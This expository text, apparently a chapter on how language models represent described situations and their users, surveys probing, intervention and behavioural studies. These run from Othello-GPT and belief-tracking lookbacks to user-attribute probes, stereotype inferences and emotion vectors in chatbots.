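A person's feeling that a chatbot understands them is poor evidence that it understands or cares. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by using simple pattern-matching to turn people's statements into questions. Users felt they had a sympathetic listener. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warn that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. They also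 note that people attribute minds along two dimensions, agency, which covers planning and communicating, and experience, which covers feeling. Evidence of agency isn't automatically evidence of experience, so a widow whose week a chatbot plans sensibly has some evidence that it is competent but none that it feels sorry for her.

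## Looking inside models for a representation of the situation

Whether a language model represents what a text describes depends partly on its internal activity. Researchers can save every number a model computes while it processes the desk message, change some of the numbers, and run the rest of the computation again. Psychologists can't do that with a human reader. Working out what the numbers stand for is harder than recording or changing them.

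### Probes and interventions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the order of events in messages like the one about the desk. She writes a few thousand short messages about offices, half with the report before the move and half with it after, and labels each message by which came first. She runs the messages through the model and saves the vector that one layer produces at the last token. Then, without changing the model, she trains a probe to predict the labels from the vectors and tests it on messages she left out of the training.

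The simplest probe is linear. It has a list of weights, w, with one weight for each entry of the activity vector x, and a single number b. For every message it computes

score = w · x + b

where w · x is the sum of each weight times its entry of x. A positive score means "report first" and a negative score means "move first". If the vector had only two entries, x = (2, −1), and training had settled on w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the score would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe would answer "report first". Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right and can pick up more tangled patterns.

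A probe's high score can be misleading. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that what a probe learns to detect depends heavily on the contrasting examples. If the texts with politicians all mention people and the other texts don't, a probe meant to detect politicians may have learned to detect people. The office probe might similarly be detecting the word "after". A nonlinear probe can also compute the order of events itself, from traces of the words that remain in the vector. And the model may contain the information without using it.

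An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe detects in a vector. The researcher changes the vector until the probe's reading flips from "report first" to "move first", then lets the remaining layers run. If the reply stops mentioning retaliation but otherwise stays sensible, the model's output depends on what she changed. If the reply turns to gibberish, that would show only that the change disrupted the model.

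Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known example in which researchers found a direction in the vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 chatbot from Anthropic, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held the activity along this direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the activity affects the output, but an effect at ten times the normal maximum is weaker evidence about what the activity does in an ordinary conversation.

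### Othello-GPT

The founding case for this kind of research, from 2022, used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

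Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was a single token, such as "E3", and the network learned to predict the next one. It was not given the board, the rules or an instruction to win. The larger of the two training sets had 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

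The network might have memorised games, so the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This copy's error rate on games outside its training data was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, only somewhat better than the roughly 27 per cent error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, but about a quarter wrong on the untrained network. If the nonlinear probes had been computing the board themselves from leftover traces of the moves, they should have done nearly as well on the untrained network.

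For the intervention, the researchers chose one square, for example a white disc on E6, and changed the network's activity until the probe read it as black. They did this in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, the derivative gives the direction in which changing x would increase L fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Developers train networks in much the same way, except that they adjust the weights instead of the activity. The researchers had to repeat the edit at every later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activity from earlier in the game and would partly undo the change. After the edit, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, including some that were illegal on the real one.

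Surface patterns in the list of moves can't easily explain this, because the list had not changed. Still, the failure of the linear probes left room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the doubt with a climate model. It may have no variable for the jet stream, and nobody would say it understands jet streams, but a powerful enough classifier could still recover the jet stream from its output.

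Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, answered much of this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and which moves are legal depends on which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs". The old labels had failed because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe, which only adds up evidence, cannot use whose turn it is to flip a disc's label.

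In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

Othello-GPT is now a historical case, and it was trained on Othello moves rather than English. It showed that training on sequences alone can produce a world model that affects the output, which some arguments about text had seemed to rule out. It gives much less reason to expect a chatbot to build a world model of an office from someone's description, because Othello moves fix the board completely and no player leaves one out or misremembers it. Even so, the network relied less on its model of the board towards the end of games, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain. Other researchers found that it also used local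 shortcuts, such as favouring edge squares late in the game.

### What a probe score is worth

A probe accuracy of 0.8 means little if the wording of the input alone is enough to reach 0.8. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes placing every probe score between a floor, which is the score reachable from the surface of the input without the model's internal activity, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows.

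normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the probe does no better than surface features alone, and 1 means it recovers everything those features miss.

For Othello, Garg built the floor from a summary of the moves that recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player had done so, and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Classifiers using only this summary were right about 0.80 of the squares, where chance is 0.46. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, which gives

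(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

So the probe did worse than someone who knew where the discs had been placed but ignored every change of colour. But with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", that baseline scored 0.81 and the linear probe scored 0.986, which closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The changes of colour are the hard part of Othello, and with these labels the probe could read nearly all of their effects.

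Garg applied the method to other well-known results. One group had reported that Meta's language model Llama-2 represents where named places are. Garg set the floor for that claim using short runs of letters in the names, since a place's spelling is a good clue to its location. Another group had reported that models represent whether a statement is true.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
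|---|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| The same squares (nonlinear probe) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Location of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on comparisons of numbers | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |

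The Othello and truth rows give accuracy. The rows on places give R², the share of the variation in location that the probe accounts for. The results on places come from the largest version of Llama-2.

The model seems to represent roughly where places are in the world. Within New York City, however, a probe of its internal activations located places no better than spelling could explain, since names there often contain a borough or a street number. A model could therefore represent world geography well without representing the layout of a city in any usable way, and saying only that it "represents space" would hide this difference.

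Results from probes trained to tell true statements from false ones are also mixed. A probe trained on sentences that compare numbers also worked for judging translations, so it had found something more general than wording. But its training included both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. When researchers trained a probe on "larger than" sentences alone and tested it on "smaller than" sentences, it was right only 7 per cent of the time on one model. It was wrong too consistently to be guessing, so it had found something systematic other than truth. It may have been responding to whether the larger number came first.

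Garg's paper is a single preprint by an independent researcher, and others have had little time to check it. The results also depend on what goes into the floor. If the Othello summary contains only the square's position and the move number, the floor drops to 0.62 and the linear black-and-white probe recovers about a third of the gap. The nonlinear probe's figure of 45 per cent is probably too low, because Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. If their best accuracy, about 0.98, held for Garg's positions, the probe would recover about 90 per cent of the gap.

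A successful intervention is still evidence of a representation when the normalised probe score is low. Li and colleagues changed the board state inside the network and its moves changed accordingly, which even a high floor cannot explain. Normalising is most useful where researchers have only a probe score, and it especially weakens claims that a model represents a user's age or education. For the order of events at the office, the floor would be the score a simple classifier could get from words like "before" and "after".

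### Beakers, boxes and beliefs

People who ask for advice describe their situations in ordinary language. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Li, Nye and Andreas, is an early study of how models represent situations described this way. It used texts about beakers of coloured liquid and about objects in a simulated house. A text might say that someone drains a beaker without saying that the beaker is then empty. The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each beaker from two language models' internal activity, and the probes recovered much of this information. Most of it seemed to come from the models' general training on text rather than their extra training on beakers.

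They also edited the activity to represent contents the text had not described. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the models' continuations often but not always fitted the edited contents, so the representation was at best approximate. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested a model on the beakers again, using its predictions instead of probes, and got contrary results. The two findings are compatible if the models carried information about the beakers but used it unreliably. Both studies are old, though, and the models were weak by present standards.

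Newer studies have also traced how a model gets from a description to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models process stories about what different characters believe in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. People reading the desk message also have to track what each person believes, since the husband and the writer disagree about the motive, and the manager may or may not know who reported him.

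In the stories, two people work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The researchers asked a model what Carla believes is in the cup (coffee) or what Bob believes is in it (he doesn't know). They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot model from 2024, along with a smaller and a larger model.

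The mechanism they found works in these steps:

1. As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob, the bottle and the drink together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the marks for "second character" and "second container" reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the marks stored at "coffee" and retrieves the mark "second drink".
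4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word in that position and copies "coffee" into the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model stores a piece of information alongside an address at an earlier point in the text, and a matching pointer at a later point. When the question requires the information, attention uses the pointer to fetch it.

The evidence comes from copying a model's internal activity from one story into another. In the original story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In the other story, the drinks are different and the right answer is tea, which comes first. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the tea story into the model's run on the coffee story. When they copied it from a layer after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activity there already encoded the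 word itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to the original question, and it does not occur in the tea story. It makes sense only if the copied activity stood for "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Guessing from which words tend to go together would hardly produce this result. The effect appeared consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

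The model uses another lookback to account for what the characters can see. If the story says Bob can observe Carla, the model forms a mark for that relation and uses it to retrieve information about Carla's actions when asked what Bob believes.

This mechanism falls well short of the psychologists' situation model, because "first character" and "second drink" are positions in a text and contain nothing about restaurants or people. But it does track who did what to which object, and who could have known about it. It works for arbitrary names and drinks, so it is not a stored answer to a familiar story. The researchers analysed only stories that the model got right, so the study explains how the model succeeds but gives little evidence of how often it does.

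The characters in these stories never empty a bottle or swap drinks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which things do change. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions to add an object to a box, remove an object, or move an object from one box to another. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

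A model could solve this by updating a record of all the boxes after every instruction, or by waiting for the question and then gathering what the text says about the box it names. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to read the location of every object from the last token before the answer, and another to read only whether each object was in the box named in the question. In CodeLlama-13B, the first probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 for objects mentioned in the text, with chance at about 0.12. The second probes' accuracy came close to 0.9, with chance at 0.5.

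They also looked for signs that the model, after reading the question, applied the instructions one at a time from layer to layer. If it did, probes should detect the box's old contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. They found no such sequence. The model seemed to collect the relevant objects all at once.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be there in a form that nobody thought to look for. With Othello, for example, linear probes failed until someone probed for "mine" and "theirs". But Tang and colleagues had evidence beyond failed probes, since their account of removal predicted mistakes that earlier tests had missed.

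When a text says "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches something like a tag to "jar", which later makes "jar" a less likely answer. The tag that affects the answer is on the object and not on the combination of object and box. In the original tests this caused no trouble, since each object was in only one box. If it had gone from that box, it had gone altogether. The researchers wrote new texts in which the shortcut should fail, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out:

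- A text puts a hat in Box 3 and then says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there isn't one. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent.
- Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one of them. The models left out the other pill in 56 and 27 per cent of cases.
- A text removes a peach and later puts it into another box. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 62 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 1 per cent.

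Erasing the tag from the models' activity brought the missing object back in well over half of the failures with the hat and the pill. It helped less with the peach, where the model must also get the order of the instructions right.

People asking for advice describe changes similar to the one in the text about the peach, such as "I stopped the blood pressure tablets in March and started them again in June." A chatbot that failed to notice that the user was taking the tablets again could give dangerous advice about a new medicine. The error nearly disappeared in the larger model, and today's chatbots are much stronger than either model, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to how they perform. But the study shows that a model can pass a test of tracking by a method that fails when the description changes slightly.

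The models in both studies look back at the text when asked a question. Those in Prakash and colleagues' study prepare for this by storing who goes with what as they process the story, but neither study found a model that keeps an updated representation of the scene. For a question like "What is in Box 1?", looking back may be enough. "Should I resign on Friday?" is harder because it doesn't mention the report, the desk or the order of events. Tang and colleagues suggest that models may fail to track a situation fully when the question isn't specified in advance. Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they reply, which may help because a step such as "Did the report come first?" specifies which fact to look up. Written steps also break a long text into shorter stretches, and Tang and colleagues found that one of the signals for tracking objects weakens over longer texts.

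### A good predictor with a bad map

A network can make good predictions from a world model that is wrong in ways nobody notices. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Although the networks' implicit map of the city was wrong, they met the usual standards for having learned it: they nearly always produced legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity.

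The researchers then checked whether the networks' predictions were consistent with any single map. Two taxi routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same next turns, but the networks' predictions often differed. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over the top of others. The networks did well on ordinary rides but much worse when detours forced them off their expected routes.

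People who ask for advice are often in unusual situations. Most people whose manager moves their desk have not just reported him, and many who have reported a manager don't have a husband telling them they are imagining things. A chatbot could give good advice about the desk, the report and the husband separately, even if its predictions implied a situation in which the three facts could not all be true.

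### Several mechanisms at once

The question of whether models understand is too broad for any of these studies to answer well. Beckmann and Queloz suggest dividing it by the kind of connection a model represents. In their terms, a model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts into facts and, in the more demanding form, updates those facts as things change. Their main example is Othello-GPT. A model has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

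Their example of a rule comes from a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle of 113 positions, as one adds hours on a clock. On this circle, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. At first, the network memorised the sums in its training set and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers who examined it found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles. It had changed from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION, Chen and colleagues' two programs for falling objects.

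For the desk message, conceptual understanding would mean knowing what a manager or a resignation is, and state-of-the-world understanding would mean knowing who reported whom and when. Principled understanding would include the rule that a manager can't retaliate for a report he doesn't know about. The lookback studies mostly concern facts and offer little evidence about whether a model has such a rule. Advice about resigning depends heavily on that rule.

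The division fits what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account of understanding, and on that account the evidence supports the view that models partly understand. But Beckmann and Queloz add that a model seldom has one mechanism for a task, which matters more for advice. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one process that puts the sum somewhere near 92 and others that work out its final digits, and together they give 95. Memorised phrases, crude shortcuts and general procedures run in parallel, in what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix", and the output depends on their combined effect. They argue that people, by contrast, can override a shortcut and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. People often don't do this, but we expect it of a good adviser.

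For the same reason, a good mechanism inside a model may not determine the model's answer. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms, arguments such as "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits". Researchers found a part of the model that handled the logical form correctly. But the model was less likely to accept an equally valid argument with absurd premises, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweighed the one that responds to the form. A chatbot might likewise correctly represent that the desk moved a week before the report and still give the advice that usually goes to people whose managers have punished them.

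## Looking inside models for a representation of the user

The desk message describes an office, but it also contains clues about the person who typed it. "My husband" will make many readers picture a woman, though a man could have written it, and the question about Friday sounds like it came from someone under strain. The studies of drinks, boxes and beliefs concerned people and objects inside a text, so separate evidence is needed to show whether a chatbot also has a model of its user.

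### Probes and a dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat, an openly available chatbot model from Meta that is now several generations old. They chose to study age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find real conversations with reliable labels for these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat invent some. A typical instruction was to write a conversation between an assistant and a male user that reflected the user's gender. This gave them 13,900 labelled conversations.

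The researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes, called reading probes, on the model's activity at the last token of that sentence. They also trained control probes on the activity at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence.

They then used both sets of probes to edit the model's activity while it wrote a reply:

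x′ = x + N v

Here x is the activity vector, v is a direction taken from a probe's weights (towards "older adult", for example), and N sets how far the activity is pushed in that direction. For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with its activity pushed towards each of two contrasting groups. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge which reply went with which group. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

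| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: successful edits | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly less accurate at reading every attribute but better at changing the replies. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the direction the probe found.

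Some edits changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first gave an answer that included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal activity towards the pattern for a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

The researchers also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings beside the conversation and let people change them. Nineteen volunteers used it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. One man hadn't told the chatbot his gender but kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed "female". He also asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he then set his socioeconomic status towards low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman who set her gender to male thought the answers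 improved, and said she was sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match who she was.

After six turns, the readings matched the age, gender and education the volunteers had reported 78 per cent of the time. All 19 volunteers had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so anyone who knew this and guessed "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have scored at least 82 per cent. The man with the dresses is better evidence, because the probe was wrong about him but right about how the chatbot was treating him. Chen, Wu and colleagues saw this happen several times.

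### What the wording gives away

One problem with the invented conversations, according to the 2026 reanalysis, is that short runs of their text predict the user's attributes about as well as the reading probes do. Garg calculated a floor for the probes, as he had for Othello, by training a classifier on these runs of text. It scored between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the attribute, while the reading probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of its floor, and every control probe scored below the floor's central estimate. The classifier did just as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation.

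This is unsurprising given the instructions. A program told to make a conversation reflect a user's gender will include plenty of hints, and a classifier that only counts words can pick them up. The probes can therefore show almost nothing beyond what the wording already reveals. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

When he trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the giveaway wording was specific to the model that wrote it. Probes trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's would have more room to outscore the classifier, which would be evidence that they detect something other than wording.

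Chen, Wu and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would also rise if the model were only collecting telltale words, because a probe at the last token can detect a word from an earlier message only after attention has carried some trace of it there, and attention has had more opportunities to do that by the later layers.

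### What the edits still show

As with Othello, the editing results still hold after the reanalysis. In the Hawaii example, the edit changed the answer even though the user's words stayed the same. Something in the model's activity can therefore adjust a reply to suit a kind of person, and can even change the facts it contains.

It is less clear that this "something" represents the user. Pushing the activity towards "older adult" might change who the model takes the questioner to be, or it might just make topics such as retirement more likely, whoever is asking. Researchers could test this by having a teenager ask how her grandmother should style her hair. If the activity represents the user, pushing it towards "older adult" should change how the model addresses the girl but have little effect on its advice about her grandmother's hair.

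The researchers also chose questions whose answers ought to vary, and mostly compared groups far apart, such as adolescents and older adults. High success rates under those conditions show that the edits can work, but not how often the model makes a similar adjustment by itself in an ordinary conversation. It did so for the man who got dress suggestions, which began before anyone had edited anything, but that is a single case.

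### Miso soup and other hints

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wanted to separate what users say about themselves from what a model infers about them. They objected that the earlier conversations revealed users' attributes mostly through the stereotypes of the program that wrote them. Their own 14,000 conversations followed fixed templates. The user opened with either a neutral greeting or a statement such as "I am a 16-year-old", then asked six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some rounds mentioned neutral things like bread, while others mentioned things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users or beer with men.

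They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three small open models. They trained the probes only on the opening messages and included a "no information" answer for openings that revealed nothing about the user. This partly answers the objection about wording, because a probe trained only on plain statements of race cannot have learned from them that miso soup is associated with being Asian.

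The hints still had large effects. The probe on Gemma labelled the user Asian 7.4 per cent of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of the time after stereotypically Asian topics. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. Part of the increase may come from the subject of the conversation, because a user who asks what else to try besides miso soup will probably get a reply full of Asian dishes, and the probe may be responding to those. Stronger evidence came when the researchers asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture". After one conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned a background.

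The probes were usually more accurate when users stated their group. In conversations on neutral topics, the probe on Llama identified the stated group more than 90 per cent of the time after six rounds, but on OLMo, accuracy for age fell to 67 per cent. When later topics clashed with what the user had stated, gender readings became less reliable on all three models, and the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations. The effect was strongest on Gemma. For several groups, including white and non-binary users, its probe gave the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39 per cent.

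These readings partly carried over into the replies. When a question depended on the user's gender, Gemma's answers mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. Llama and OLMo showed no consistent increase, so a shift inside a model doesn't always change its replies.

Neplenbroek and colleagues could often correct the problem by pushing the activity back towards the stated group. The replies then mentioned that group more often, though if the researchers pushed too hard, the model wrote only the group's name. Pushing towards "no information" generally failed, and answers to the indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. In these models, it seems easier to replace one assumption about the user with another than to remove it.

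### No fixed place for the inference

Researchers using a probe have to choose which token's activity to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead started with a guess the model had made about a user and traced it back through the network to find the circuit behind it, meaning the small set of units and connections that did most to produce it.

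In one of their examples, a user says they go to the gym regularly and lift heavy weights, then asks for the box of basic facts from an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The researchers wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to the entry for gender, so that the next word had to be a guess at the user's gender. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Male". Several neurons contributed differently depending on the gender. One of them contributed more in every "male" example than in any of the others.

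Arora and colleagues report that the model did not store such inferences at a fixed token position, which makes them hard to find and read. They call their examples "relatively contrived" and leave a fuller study to later work, so the observation is preliminary. It fits the studies of drinks and boxes, in which models gathered facts from the text when a question required them. A model might likewise hold scattered clues about a user and infer "male" from them only when the conversation makes gender relevant.

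Chen, Wu and colleagues added the sentence "I think the age of this user is" for their reading probes, which may have prompted the model to infer the user's age. If so, the probes read an inference that the model might never have made while recommending an exercise plan.

### The user's feelings and the assistant's

For advice about resigning, the writer's state of mind probably matters more than their age or gender. The most detailed evidence on emotions comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed some patterns that also occur in neutral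 text and called the resulting direction an emotion vector.

The vectors responded to feelings that a message only implied. In one message, a user had been out of work for eighteen months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The message activated the "desperate" vector, though it didn't contain the word.

But an emotion vector does not necessarily show how the user feels. In another test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed one digit to raise the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, even on the user's happy words. The user wasn't terrified, so the activity seems to have reflected the danger in the situation described. Similarly, a strong "afraid" reading on the desk message could mean that the model was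 representing a threat to the writer's job, whether or not the writer was afraid.

The researchers tested whether the model represents the user's emotions separately from the emotional tone of its own reply. They wrote eight messages that each called for a reply in a different tone from the message itself, including one from someone whose boss had fired them after fifteen years without warning. They measured activity along the model's emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply began. The two sets of measurements were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). Activity along the "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight messages, and the measurements there predicted the reply's emotional tone better than those from the user's message did (r = 0.87 against 0.59).

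So the model distinguishes the two, at least partly by where they occur in the text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports a further result from the same study, that the model has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. These labels are relative, like "mine" and "theirs" in Othello. The user is presumably the present speaker while the model processes the user's message, and the other speaker once the reply starts.

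Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of how a particular speaker feels. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe did much better than chance on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, and the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of its training examples. They did find that when a text returned to someone mentioned earlier, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. A model may therefore recover a user's distress from earlier messages when it becomes relevant, rather than representing it throughout the conversation.

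Changing the model's emotion vectors affected what it did. When researchers pushed it towards "blissful" on the words describing an activity, for instance, it became more likely to choose that activity. This is evidence about the assistant's preferences. To run a comparable test of how the model represents the user, researchers could weaken its representation of the user's fear and check whether its advice became less cautious.

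The paper calls these patterns "functional emotions". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) disputes how far they work like emotions, arguing that they change the model's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. The dispute matters little to the desk writer, because a model could represent someone's fear accurately without being afraid.

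### Recognising a frightened employee

A chatbot could plausibly detect fear in the desk message, which would give it some reason to answer gently and warn against a hasty decision. But "frightened employee" is only a schema, and this employee may be more angry than frightened. They may even have an offer from another firm that expires on Friday. Advice to wait a few weeks is sensible for most frightened employees, but this one could lose the new job by following it.

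Assumptions about income could do harm that is harder to notice. A chatbot that assumed the writer was poor might not suggest seeing an employment lawyer, much as Llama-2-Chat left out the direct flights. The reply would look complete, so the writer would have no reason to suspect that another user would have got more suggestions.

Users can correct some of this by stating the facts that matter, which the evidence suggests models usually retain. Asking the chatbot what it has assumed may not help. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested models with users who never stated their race, gender, age or class. When these users asked directly what group they belonged to, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2 per cent of the time, even where the probes showed that the hints had shifted the models' activity. Those were small models, and a current chatbot may reveal its assumptions more often.

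## Testing models on changed, incomplete and long descriptions

People who ask a chatbot for advice see only its reply, so a representation of the office inside the model helps them only if it affects that reply. Researchers can test this from the outside by changing a description and comparing the answers. The advice on the desk message should change if the move came before the report, but not if "boss" replaces "manager". A model has to pass both tests, because a program that always advised keeping a written record would pass the second, and one that changed its advice whenever any word changed would pass the first.

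A model may give a wrong answer for at least two reasons. It may be unable to work out the situation, or it may be able to but not do so when the question is asked in a particular way. A right answer to a changed description is evidence that the model didn't just give a stock reply, but only for the kinds of change the researchers tried.

### Following objects through a story

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and language models the same kind of short story about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, and the reader has to say where the key is. The simplest stories had one object in one place. The hardest stories given to people had three objects whose moves overlapped, and the models also got stories with four objects.

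Forty-eight native English speakers had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer. The analysis left out anyone who scored below 50 per cent on a task. When people had to supply the location themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent on the simplest stories to 65.0 on the hardest. When they chose between answers, it fell from 89.0 to 76.0. Each step up in complexity multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.68, so a reader who gets 80 per cent right would get about 73 per cent right on stories one step harder. Harder stories are also longer, but how recently a story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so people seem to have struggled with the number of things to keep track of.

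The main test for the models compared the probabilities they gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation of the story, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In a family of open models called Pythia, accuracy rose from 53.5 per cent for the smallest, with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to 89.6 per cent for the largest, with 12 billion. A model with 410 million already did about as well as people. The Pythia models also got worse as the stories became more complex, though size helped. In another family, OLMo 2, complexity lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model and by only 7 for the 13-billion one. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, showed no decline and stayed close to perfect at every level of complexity.

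Word associations don't explain these scores. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original when the researchers replaced the keys and photos with invented words such as "kel", or with things nobody keeps in a drawer, such as a volcano or silence.

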